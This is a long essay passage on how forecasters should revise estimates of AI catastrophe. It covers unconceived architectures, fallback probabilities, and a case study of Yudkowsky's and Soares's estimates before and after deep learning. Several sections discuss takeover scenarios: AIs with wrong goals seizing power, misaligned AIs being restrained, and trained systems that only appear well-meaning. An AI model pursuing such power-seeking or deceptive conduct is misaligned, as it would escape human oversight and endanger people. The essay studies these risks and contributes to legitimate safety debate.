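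Pettigrew thinks old credences guide a person only while they keep their "normative authority", and that learning of a new possibility often removes it. This tends to happen when people realise they would have set a credence differently had they known of the possibility from the start. Someone who thought a friend must be liberal, centrist or conservative, and then learns the friend might be a leftist, will rethink their view of the friend's politics but not their estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild. By this test, a forecaster who learns about trained networks may have to rethink how hard alignment is, but can keep their view that power helps with most goals.

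Pettigrew, though, treats a credence's loss of authority as a psychological fact about the person, not an obligation. So a pessimist who hears about trained networks and feels no urge to reconsider hasn't broken any of Pettigrew's rules.

### Judging what the old theory would have predicted

By the time people add trained networks to their list, they usually know a lot about how such networks behave. This creates a problem that *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) first identified. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that someone already knows for certain can't raise or lower their confidence in anything, because their confidence already reflects it. Yet scientists often count old facts in favour of new theories. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists rightly took the explanation as strong support for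 the theory.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's solution is to go back and fill in the missing numbers. The inspector asks how probable contaminated strips would have seemed before she ran the tests, and then how probable the results would be if the strips were contaminated. A forecaster can likewise ask how dangerous trained networks would have seemed before anyone had seen a capable one, and then revise that figure based on how they turned out. Alternatively, the forecaster can make a single judgement with all the facts in view. But they can't mix the two methods. Someone who settles on 60% partly because language models understand ordinary requests, and then drops to 40% for the same reason, has counted that fact twice.

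It is hard to judge in hindsight how likely an outcome was, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose two people start at 95% for catastrophe and then update on the fact that today's models mostly do what people mean. Both think this behaviour was 90% likely if no catastrophe is coming. A pessimist decides that it was also 80% likely if catastrophe is coming, since any capable system would learn to understand people, so the pessimist's estimate of catastrophe falls only to about 94%. An optimist remembers the theory of catastrophe as predicting machines that take every request literally, and decides that the behaviour was only 10% likely if catastrophe is coming, so the optimist's estimate falls to about 68%.

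Neither the pessimist nor the optimist is lying. The pessimist may have forgotten how surprising a helpful chatbot would once have been, and the optimist may have treated a warning about superintelligence as a prediction about much weaker systems. They disagree about what an old theory implied rather than about the evidence, and both already know which answer would suit them.

What people wrote at the time is better evidence than what they remember. If nobody wrote anything relevant, people can try to derive the new architecture's behaviour from the theory's premises and check whether the same premises would have yielded the opposite behaviour just as easily. If so, the theory made no prediction and deserves no credit or blame. If the derivation works in only one direction, it can count as evidence even though the outcome was already known. Daniel Garber argued in 1983 that in such cases,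 discovering the connection between theory and fact is what supports the theory.

### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

Missing one architecture might be bad luck, or it might mean that people are generally poor at listing them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the more pessimistic case about science in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Konstantinou (2022) calls this method eliminative inference in a handout on *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly adopted theories their predecessors never thought of, even though those theories fitted the predecessors' evidence about as well as the ones they held. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably also have rivals like these that no one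 has thought of yet.

Philosophers have objected to this in several ways:

- Mizrahi (2019), in *An absurd consequence of Stanford's new induction over the history of science*, argues that the reasoning defeats itself. Philosophers have a record of overlooking things too, so anyone who accepts Stanford's induction should also doubt the philosophical conclusion he draws from it.
- *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* complains that nobody has said precisely which unconceived alternatives are *relevant*.
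- Other critics, as Sample, in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, reports, think that particular circumstances explain why scientists missed their successors' theories. If so, past failures say less about the present.

The complaint about relevance has a fairly good answer for AI. An unknown architecture is relevant if engineers might well use it to build superintelligence and it would change the probability of catastrophe. The appeal to circumstances is harder to dismiss. People may have underrated neural networks partly because nobody could afford to train very large ones, so their abilities were hard to foresee. Researchers can now test ideas at a much larger scale, but an idea that needs far more computing power than anyone has today could be just as easy to underrate.

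Stanford's argument also applies to part of the case for catastrophe. Someone who concludes that alignment will fail because every known method would fail is arguing by elimination. So is an optimist who finds a flaw in every known route to catastrophe and concludes that no route exists. Both need a reason to think their list is nearly complete, and that is harder to believe after they failed to anticipate the new architecture.

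### How much room to leave for further surprises

People who have been surprised before don't always expect to be surprised again. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who has repeatedly abandoned her beliefs after surprising observations but never suspects that her current beliefs might be incomplete. It contrasts her with an agent who knows she may be missing something. The second agent can't say what she will discover, but she can judge how likely a discovery is and how much it would matter to her. Karni and Vierø (2016) similarly extended their own approach to cover beliefs about the chance of discovering something that nobody can yet imagine.

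Forecasters have some basis for judging how likely an unlisted architecture is, because people apparently learn which situations are likely to surprise them, as Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty*. Suppose a forecaster thinks that experts' lists of future architectures are equally likely to be good, with a 5% chance of omitting the one that people end up using, or poor, with a 50% chance. The forecaster should then give unlisted architectures a probability of 27.5%. After one omission, the chance that the lists are poor rises from 50% to 91%, and the probability for unlisted architectures rises to about 46%.

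One miss makes such a large difference here because the forecaster had no idea how good the lists were. Someone who has strong independent grounds for trusting the lists should revise their estimate less. Someone who expects superintelligence very soon should also revise less, since engineers would have little time to switch to another method. But if a forecaster thought the old list was complete, found that it wasn't, and now treats the new list as complete, they need a good explanation of what has changed.

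In a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that rationality strictly limits how people can expect to respond to future awareness growth (becoming aware of possibilities they hadn't considered), but hardly limits how they respond once it has happened. Conservation of expected evidence suggests why, since it also limits the changes of mind that people can expect.

Near-certainty of catastrophe is harder to sustain when a forecaster reserves more probability for unlisted architectures. Suppose they reserve 46% and put the chance of catastrophe at 97% for the listed ones. To be 95% sure overall, they must put the chance at about 93% for the unlisted ones, knowing only that those systems would be superintelligent.

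## When a detailed picture fails: how far to retreat, and in which direction

Someone who loses faith in the detailed picture behind their estimate will probably be told to be more uncertain. For an event that either happens or doesn't, that advice can mean several things, some of which wouldn't change the estimate.

### What wider uncertainty means for a yes-or-no event

Becoming less certain about a quantity such as next year's rainfall means allowing for a wider range of values. Catastrophe has no such range because it either happens or doesn't, and a forecaster usually reports a single probability for it.

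A forecaster who becomes less certain of their detailed picture of the system can move their credence in catastrophe towards a fallback estimate, the credence they would hold if the picture were wrong. The fallback need not be 50%, though people often assume it must be. If someone gives a lottery ticket a 30% chance of winning because they think they have found a pattern in past draws, and the pattern turns out to be spurious, they should go back to one in several million. Moving towards the fallback can also raise a credence. An optimist might put catastrophe at 2% if their picture of AI as a harmless tool is right and at 30% if it is wrong. If their trust in the picture drops from 90% to 30%, their estimate rises from about 5% to about 22%.

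A credence can also become less stable without changing. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which could be biased to any degree. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the estimate for the first barely moves, but the estimate for the second rises to 80%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a credence resilient if it holds steady under new information, and another philosopher, James Joyce, treated this kind of stability as a sign of how much evidence supports a credence. A forecaster whose picture of AI has failed might therefore stay at 70% but expect that figure to move a lot. The limits on later changes of mind allow little of this instability when a credence is near certainty, so a person who describes their 99% as fragile should probably already be lower.

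Finally, a forecaster can replace the single number with a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model will produce inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of 40%. A range can also widen on only one side. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates, each with an upper and a lower bound, from 241 language models. Newer models gave higher upper bounds than older ones, but their lower bounds were not detectably different and their central estimates were no higher. Their estimates were therefore more uncertain but no closer to 50%. Similarly, a forecaster whose range becomes 60% to 97% is no longer nearly certain of catastrophe, but still accepts that near-certainty could be justified.

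### The formula for a failed argument

The first of these meanings has a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that anyone who wants the real probability also has to allow for a flaw in the argument. With C for catastrophe, as before, and D for the claim that the detailed picture is right,

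*P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D)*

P(D) is the person's trust in the picture, and P(C | not D) is the fallback estimate. All the probabilities assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

Ord and his co-authors studied very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. They add that the effect is symmetric, so doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate.

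Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 99% if their picture is right and 50% if it is wrong, and is 95% confident that it is right. Their overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 97%. If a change of architecture cuts their confidence in the picture to 10%, the estimate falls to about 55%. If they put catastrophe at 90% rather than 50% when the picture is wrong, the estimate would fall only to about 91%.

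| Trust in the picture | Fallback 20% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% | Fallback 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 40% | 52% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| 10% | 28% | 55% | 91% | 95% |

While the person trusts the picture, any fallback above 19% keeps them at 95% overall. At 40% trust they need a fallback of at least 92%, and at 10% trust they need almost 95%. By then they have to be nearly certain of catastrophe without the picture, so the picture adds little to their confidence.

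Someone unsure of both inputs can put ranges into the formula. If trust is between 10% and 50% and the fallback is between 50% and 90%, the estimate ranges from 55% to just under 95%.

### The fallback depends on which part failed

A picture of AI can be wrong in one part and right in the rest. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the risk of an asteroid impact, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics, and the model would contain the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth. The theory and the model need only be adequate for their purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many uses, but not for describing electrons in atoms.

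In the case for catastrophe, the theory might be that a capable agent with the wrong goals will seize power, and the model might be an agent whose goals programmers wrote by hand. A change of architecture damages the model far more than the theory. Suppose a person starts with these figures:

- 90% trust in the theory, 95% trust in the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% trust in the calculations
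- a 99% chance of catastrophe if the whole picture is right
- an 80% chance if the theory is adequate but something else in the picture is wrong
- a 30% chance if the theory itself is wrong

Their trust in the whole picture is about 85%, and their overall estimate is about 91%. Then they learn that AI will be a trained network, and their trust in the model drops from 95% to 20%. Trust in the whole picture falls to about 18%, but the estimate falls only to about 78%.

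The estimate doesn't fall further because the fallback has risen from 47% to 74%. If the picture fails, the most likely reason is now that only the model was wrong, whereas before the news it was that the theory was wrong. If the person had kept using the old fallback, their estimate would have dropped to 57%, which is too low by their own figures. Someone who thinks the surprise about architecture also discredits the theory should lower that 90% as well, which would reduce the estimate further.

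### Where a fallback comes from

Scott Alexander's 2010 post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* considers which starting point a person should return to when they doubt an argument. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone with no other information should be much less confident than that, because people make programming errors and muddled assumptions far more often than one time in a billion. Alexander argues that a possible flaw should move the estimate back toward its starting point, here 50%, because it takes strong information to move an estimate far from there, and a flaw weakens the information. This is his reply to the objection that an error could just as easily mean the model's figure was too low. If a madman said an angel had promised the incumbent the same odds, nobody would argue for accepting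 them because they were as likely to be too low as too high.

His other case is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob. Bob's chance of winning starts at one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works don't change it, because the lottery is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else. So a person can stay very confident despite doubting a particular argument if they would have been that confident without it.

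For AI catastrophe, people don't agree on a starting probability. Splitting the future evenly between catastrophe and survival makes catastrophe 50% likely, but splitting it evenly between extinction, permanent loss of control and neither makes catastrophe 67% likely, even though nothing about the world has changed. Even in Alexander's election example, 50% was a simplification, since a footnote puts congressional incumbents' chance of winning at around 90%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of AI catastrophe have no historical data to draw on and no standard method.

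Other people's opinions don't provide a clear substitute, because human experts don't converge on a figure. Language models in the 2026 study did converge, with an average of 10.2%, but they learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judges would be.

Even a little deference to other people noticeably changes an extreme estimate. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, gave the example of someone at 1%. If they come to think there is a 90% chance that 1% is the right figure, a 2% chance that 30% is, and an 8% chance that zero is, their estimate rises to 1.5%. By the same arithmetic, someone at 99% who comes to think there is a 2% chance that 30% is right and an 8% chance that 100% is falls to 97.7%. This cuts their odds by more than half, from 99 to 1 to about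 42 to 1.

A better basis for a high fallback is a second argument for catastrophe that doesn't need the failed picture. Ord and colleagues note that adding an independent argument always reduces the chance that every argument fails. If two arguments are each 80% likely to be sound and fail independently, both fail only 4% of the time. If the second fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, both fail 12% of the time. As with robustness across models, much depends on whether the two share an assumption. A person who has stopped expecting AI to have hand-written utility functions, but whose fallback is 90% because "an AI will still maximise something", may still be relying on part of the old picture.

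### Yudkowsky's rocket

Yudkowsky does have an argument for a high fallback. In 2023 the hosts of the *Bankless* podcast asked him what a good outcome would look like, and he answered, "It looks like me being wrong." He was sure he was wrong about something, but he argued that when people build a rocket for the first time, a mistake is much more likely to make it explode than to make it go twice as high on half the fuel.

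In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky accepted that survival is close to impossible if his picture is right, so nearly all hope of survival comes from the cases where it is wrong. The rocket analogy is a reason to think people rarely survive in those cases either.

MIRI's earlier dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* makes a similar point. One character asks for proof that a spaceplane aimed at the Moon won't get there. The other admits that realistic calculations are too hard, but says that even with no atmosphere and rockets that fly in straight lines, pointing the nose at the Moon doesn't seem to work, and real-world complications don't make the trip any easier. A comment on *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* reasons the same way without the rocket analogy, arguing that if surviving superintelligence is like solving an engineering problem, finding it weirder than expected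 doesn't make people able to solve it, because almost any set of actions still fails.

This is a good argument against taking comfort from surprise alone. Someone who expected designed agents and got trained networks can't conclude that the danger has passed. But the argument justifies staying near-certain after the picture fails only if mistakes lead to survival no more than about one time in twenty, and real rockets did much better. After SpaceX's Falcon 1 crashed on its first flight in 2006, The Space Review counted the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families. Twenty-five succeeded, two partly succeeded and 21 failed. A 44% chance that humanity doesn't survive would be horrifying, but someone who keeps 10% trust in their original picture and uses the 44% rate for the rest would go from 99% to about 50%.

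A defender of the analogy can fairly object to using 44%, because the engineers of these rockets understood combustion, tested engines on the ground and often started from a working missile, whereas people who train neural networks understand very little of what goes on inside them. The analogy then depends on how little today's developers understand. It also depends, like the premise about a fatal first failure, on how much they can learn from weaker systems.

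### Whose mistake is it?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the probability of doom at around 5%, objected that Yudkowsky had cast himself as the engineer who says a rocket will fly, when he is the outside critic who lists reasons why it won't. If the critic turns out to be wrong about how rockets work, the rocket's chances go up.

By conservation of expected evidence, Pope is right that finding an error in his arguments should make Yudkowsky less pessimistic. Pope could think of only one kind of position from which an error should make Yudkowsky more pessimistic. Yudkowsky would have to have started with a one in a million chance of survival, before looking at any arguments, and then found arguments that raised it to one in ten thousand. But Pope's objection doesn't establish how much less pessimistic Yudkowsky should become, and Yudkowsky could accept it while lowering his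 probability of catastrophe only from 99% to 97%.

Commenters on Pope's essay got closer to that. One described an engineer who lists everything that could go wrong with a spacecraft and notices that the heat of re-entry will destroy it, but doesn't think of inventing better heat-resistant tiles. This is an ordinary way to become too pessimistic. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky meant something narrower, that engineers hardly ever solve a problem by accident without noticing it. Edison didn't stumble on tungsten for his light bulbs, and nobody made the change for decades. The two comments are compatible, because somebody might invent the tiles on purpose. If a critic has overlooked a solution, the project can go better than the critic expects through competent work, without luck.

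The second commenter then reconstructed the argument as a claim about track records. Problems usually turn out to be harder than most people think, as Yudkowsky says this one is, and it would be unusual for this one to be easier than people think. But "people" includes both the builders and their critics, and outside observers overestimate difficulty fairly often. Pope gave an example from machine learning. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two networks against each other, were too finicky to have worked on the first try. Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, said that they did, with less than a day's work. This is a single case, and it concerns making AI capable rather than making it safe, but it shows that a person can overestimate how hard a technical problem is, which the rocket argument treats as surprising.

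### What ignorance supports

A broader reply is that the ignorance the rocket argument relies on also weakens the case for doom. If nobody understands trained networks well enough to be confident of making them safe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what goals they will have, or that all current safety work will fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that watching a system's outputs in a laboratory is unlikely to show for certain how it will behave elsewhere. Neither optimists nor pessimists can therefore treat the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, as proof of what a superintelligence will do.

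Yudkowsky's answer, from the same interview, is that he couldn't predict which moves Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, would make against him, but could predict that it would win. He also had little idea what goals training would put into an AI. His argument required only that, for nearly any goal, an AI could find a use for the atoms in people and their farms that it preferred to leaving them alone. If so, he can be confident about the result without knowing the details, just as someone can expect a lottery ticket to lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn.

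The comparison with Stockfish assumes that the AI and humanity are opponents. Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, because its programmers built it to win at chess, but people disagree about whether a superintelligence would have a goal incompatible with human survival.

The lottery analogy has a different problem, which is that AI developers are trying to rig the draw in humanity's favour. Alexander could ignore the chance that his lottery was rigged because nobody had more reason to rig it for Bob than for the other players. Developers may be bad at rigging theirs, and they may be selecting for systems that only look well-meaning, but the chance that they succeed can't be ignored. Suppose survival has a one in a thousand chance if training picks goals more or less at random, and a 50% chance if developers have real influence over the goals. Someone who gives the second possibility only a 20%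 chance should put survival at about 10%. Catastrophe is still about 90% likely on these figures, so the lottery argument supports a very high risk. But to reach 99%, the person would have to be about 98% sure that developers' efforts hardly affect the draw, and ignorance about neural networks doesn't justify that confidence.

Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of the space of possible minds as a huge sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, because engineers don't sample from the whole sphere. They can build only the minds that a few practical training methods produce from the available data, most of which people wrote, and he expects those minds to resemble humans more than the sphere suggests. This claim about trained networks could be false, but anyone who doesn't know how training shapes goals has to give it some weight, and the more weight they give it, the further they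 must move from near-certainty of catastrophe.

### MacAskill's question and the burden of proof

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had explained that they think today's safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill objected, asking how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient. The claim has to cover all the work people do now, including work done with help from AIs close to human level, and with extra time gained by restraining misaligned AIs or making deals with them. It also has to imply that nothing but a global moratorium makes a meaningful difference to the risk, even on average.

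His own view was that the risk of an AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high", and he gave 1% to 40% as an example. That range is very wide, with odds at the top 66 times those at the bottom, but it excludes near-certainty. He also said that he was more optimistic than several colleagues who share his general outlook, and that he had given 1% to 10% in an interview, depending on the exact meaning of the question.

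*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* supports MacAskill's objection with a story in which developers first make AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then direct them to solve the rest of the alignment problem. According to the post, the book's argument is not completely false, but it doesn't justify its authors' level of confidence. A plausible story of success is enough to challenge that confidence, because near-certainty of catastrophe requires every such story to be very improbable. The story doesn't show that everyone will be fine, since each step could fail.

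One commenter reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anyone should be so confident that present work *is* sufficient and a moratorium unnecessary. The commenter doubted that the measures MacAskill favoured would bring the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable level such as 0.1%.

A forecaster at 60% can accept both MacAskill's question, which challenges anyone at 99%, and the commenter's, which challenges anyone at 1%. Neither question justifies starting at one extreme and staying there until proven wrong. Someone who can't show that safety work will fail hasn't shown that it will succeed, and the reverse is also true.

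A burden of proof makes more sense when people are deciding what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. When the stakes are high, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. On this view, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, even if the chance of catastrophe is only 10%.

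Rob Bensinger of MIRI made much the same case in his reply to MacAskill. He listed the assumptions he thought MacAskill's optimism required, and wrote that it seemed hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together. That leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misdescribed several of his views, and that a 10% chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he had argued against.

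That reply is correct, and it applies to much of the dispute. Bensinger's plane analogy is a strong argument for precautions if the risk is 10%, and it would be just as strong at 40% or 99%, so it can't help anyone choose between those figures. The choice still matters in practice. Someone certain that all safety research will fail has no reason to fund it except to gain time or prepare for a halt, whereas someone who puts the risk at 40% may think that research, regulation and a slower pace would each save many lives on average. MacAskill feared that readers who accepted the higher figure would neglect those easier gains, or conclude that a global ban would never happen and give up.

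## A worked case: the estimates of Yudkowsky and Soares before and after deep learning

Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reaching the same conclusion whatever people build, and defenders answer that the architecture never mattered. Judging between these views requires knowing what the two men expected before deep learning and how confident they were. Their writings from those years show this only in part, but they contradict some popular accounts.

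### What Yudkowsky expected people to build

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky hoped to build a superintelligence. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that his small team would build one between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute that became MIRI worked on a programming language, Flare, for this purpose. In 2005 Yudkowsky still described a project in which a few brilliant programmers would turn his theory of intelligence into code.

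In a blog post of November 2008, Yudkowsky ruled out general intelligence from symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with, even on a computer as big as the moon. He was unimpressed by neural networks too. He wrote that they had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, though this alone proved nothing. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* summarises the post as saying that the two approaches are just two of many possible designs. Some people still remember him as betting on symbolic AI. One critic claimed more recently that he still favoured it around 2015, then looked up the old exchange in January 2026 and called that recollection unreliable.

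Yudkowsky's expectations are clearest in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI would "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of the term as a local jump in ability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else. He pictured a small team in a basement that finds some deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The team would need very little computing power.

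Yudkowsky's list did include trained systems, however. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected to a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed an AI that learns by reinforcement, and he thought Yudkowsky had confused this general framework with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Whoever was right, Yudkowsky had considered a trained design and judged it dangerous years before deep learning took off. The change of architecture therefore mostly changed the probabilities he assigned to possibilities he already knew about.

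He admitted his mistakes about neural networks gradually. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, acknowledged that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. By 2021 he was calling it a very unpleasant surprise that such simple architectures could begin to generalise. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought its method could, and that he had been wrong about "what happens if you keep on stacking more transformer layers". (Transformers are the kind of neural network behind language models.)

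He has made these admissions about what trained networks can do, but not about how dangerous they are. It is also unclear when he began to expect that a superintelligence would be a trained network.

### How strongly the two stated the risk

Yudkowsky (2008) warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people overestimate how well they understand AI and have little data for quantifying its risks. This was the finished version of the chapter Hibbard had criticised. According to a textbook passage in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he thought designers should build in friendliness from the start. Someone could accept all of this and put the probability of catastrophe at either 10% or 99%.

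Yudkowsky's earliest number comes from his later recollection, reported by Garfinkel, that his credence in doom in the early 2010s was "around the 50% range". In 2016 he wrote that once AI had reached a certain level, he would be "pretty shocked" if the world as we know it lasted another two years. In a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. The introduction to the chat also quotes Soares's probability of about 85% that AGI arrives by 2070, which is not his probability of catastrophe.

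| When | Who | Statement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Designers should build in friendliness from the start | No number |
| Early 2010s | Yudkowsky | A later recollection of his own view | "Around the 50% range" |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky | "Pretty shocked" if the world lasts two years past a certain point | No number |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | The situation looks "incredibly grim" | No number |
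| 2021 | Soares | Comments on Carlsmith's report | About 77% by 2070, or about 90% if the technology arrives by then |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | Humanity can only hope to "die with dignity" | "Virtually 100%", in Garfinkel's paraphrase |
| 2025 | Both | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | No number |
| 2026 | Both | No new statement known | No number |

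Yudkowsky has given few p(doom) figures, perhaps partly because he dislikes them, so other people have guessed. In 2023 Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk is above 90%. One list puts him above 95%, a critic of the 2025 book used 99.5%, and a commenter on Garfinkel's essay used 99.99%. The odds in these guesses run from 9 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1, which is too wide a range to treat as a single estimate.

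So there is one remembered estimate from Yudkowsky from before deep learning, 50%, and none from Soares. It is also unclear whether the 50% was the overall probability of catastrophe or the probability given superintelligence. Three accounts of how Yudkowsky's confidence developed fit at least some of this evidence.

### Was he confident all along?

On one account, Yudkowsky always thought catastrophe was nearly certain if anyone built a superintelligence, and deep learning changed only the details. That account is coherent if he thought the probability of catastrophe was high for every architecture he took seriously.

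The clearest support for this view comes from Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI and stressed that he was giving only his own understanding. He wrote in 2025 that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AI, and that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien says the hard part is that far more possible powerful systems are indifferent to human flourishing than care about it. The 2016 statement suggests a similar level of confidence, though "the world as we know it" could end without a catastrophe.

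The remembered 50% is the main difficulty, but it could be consistent with constant confidence if it included the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence for a long time. For example, a 53% chance that someone builds one in the period considered, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if they do, give an overall estimate of about 50%. Nothing in the recollection confirms that he meant this.

"All along" also can't include 2001, when Yudkowsky was trying to build a superintelligence as fast as he could. He is unlikely to have done that if he was sure the result would kill everyone. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has since disowned his work from before 2003 and has described his early plans as neglecting how hard alignment is.

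Sabien adds that deep learning makes things worse, because aligning a machine would have been hard even if people thoroughly understood it, and now they don't. This is compatible with an estimate that was high all along, but only if it had room to rise. Going from 97% to 99% looks like a small change, but it triples the odds. Sabien also allows one exception to the claim that architecture doesn't matter, since some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible. This exception is important because someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in general would place most of their hope in it.

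### Did his confidence rise with deep learning?

In Barnett's view, deep learning turned a possible catastrophe into a probable one, which he illustrated with a person whose estimate rises from 5% to 95%. For this to be right, Yudkowsky must have thought trained networks were more dangerous than the alternatives *before* he expected them to succeed.

There is decent evidence that Yudkowsky thought neural networks would be harder to make safe. Gwern Branwen, a writer who followed neural networks closely at the time, recalls that Yudkowsky's main objection was that a network would be an inscrutable black box, much harder to trust with great power than a system designed to be mathematically tractable. Bensinger wrote in 2021 that MIRI considered deep learning impossible to align in its current form, and had therefore gambled on finding approaches that were easier to align.

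A change in the probability assigned to each architecture could then account for the whole rise. Suppose someone in the early 2010s put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if AI was a trained network and 45% if it was anything else, and thought there was a 10% chance it would be a trained network. Their overall estimate would have been 50%. If they later raised that 10% to 90%, their overall estimate would have risen to 90%, even though they considered each architecture as dangerous as before. Conservation of expected evidence permits this, since learning that AI would not be a trained network would have lowered the estimate to 45%.

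The 45% figure for the alternatives is the weak point. Bensinger said MIRI expected its gamble on safer approaches to fail, so the institute doesn't seem to have thought survival was more likely than not if people avoided neural networks. If the true figure for the alternatives was 80%, a 10% weight on networks already gives an overall estimate of 81.5%, and the change of architecture can explain only a modest rise from there.

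Other changes in the same years may have contributed to Yudkowsky's pessimism. AI arrived faster than he expected, companies began to compete over it, and nobody solved alignment. His 2021 remark was about humanity's whole position, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of his pessimism to the properties of neural networks.

### Did good and bad news cancel out?

A third account is that some facts about deep learning should have reassured Yudkowsky and others should have alarmed him, leaving his estimate roughly unchanged. For this to hold, the likelihood ratios must multiply to about one. Suppose that models' grasp of ordinary human requests divides the odds of catastrophe by three, their opacity multiplies the odds by two, and their early arrival multiplies them by one and a half. If each figure is already adjusted for the others, the odds stay the same.

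This can happen, but an exact balance would be a coincidence, and the factors are easy to invent afterwards. Someone who claims such a balance should be willing to name the good news and say how much it helped.

Yudkowsky did name some good news in 2021. He had once argued that an AI would need to rewrite itself to gain abilities quickly, but trained networks were improving quickly without doing so. That was alarming, but it also made him find it more plausible that the world would spend a while with AI at interesting levels short of superintelligence. People might use that time to study these systems. He then said it was not clear that this helped anything. If he gave the good news almost no weight, it can't have offset the bad news.

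Cancellation therefore has the least support of the three, at least for the change from the 2000s to 2021. It might describe the years since 2022, when his public statements stayed about as bleak while the models changed enormously, but he has given no numbers to confirm it.

The texts best fit a mixture of the other two accounts. Yudkowsky seems to have had a high estimate for trained networks from early on, a somewhat lower one for the systems he hoped people would build, and an overall estimate that rose as networks became the dominant approach. If so, the change of architecture could have raised his confidence even though his argument about networks is old. The size of the increase depends on his estimate for the alternatives, which he doesn't seem to have published. Soares's estimates can't be tested this way because the earliest number for him dates from 2021.

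### What years of failed attempts add

Yudkowsky and his colleagues also spent many years trying to solve alignment and did not succeed. Their failure is a separate reason for pessimism, but most of their work was on idealised agents with explicit goals, so it is unclear how far that failure applies to trained networks.

MIRI's research might have failed for a general reason, such as that people can't align any superintelligence in the time available, or for a reason specific to the problem it chose. Only the general reason would also apply to trained networks. Suppose someone gives the general reason a probability of 40%. If it holds, the research was bound to fail. If it doesn't, the research might still have failed because writing down values precisely is especially hard, or because MIRI was small.

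| Chance the work fails even without a general obstacle | Probability of a general obstacle after the failure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 95% | 41% |

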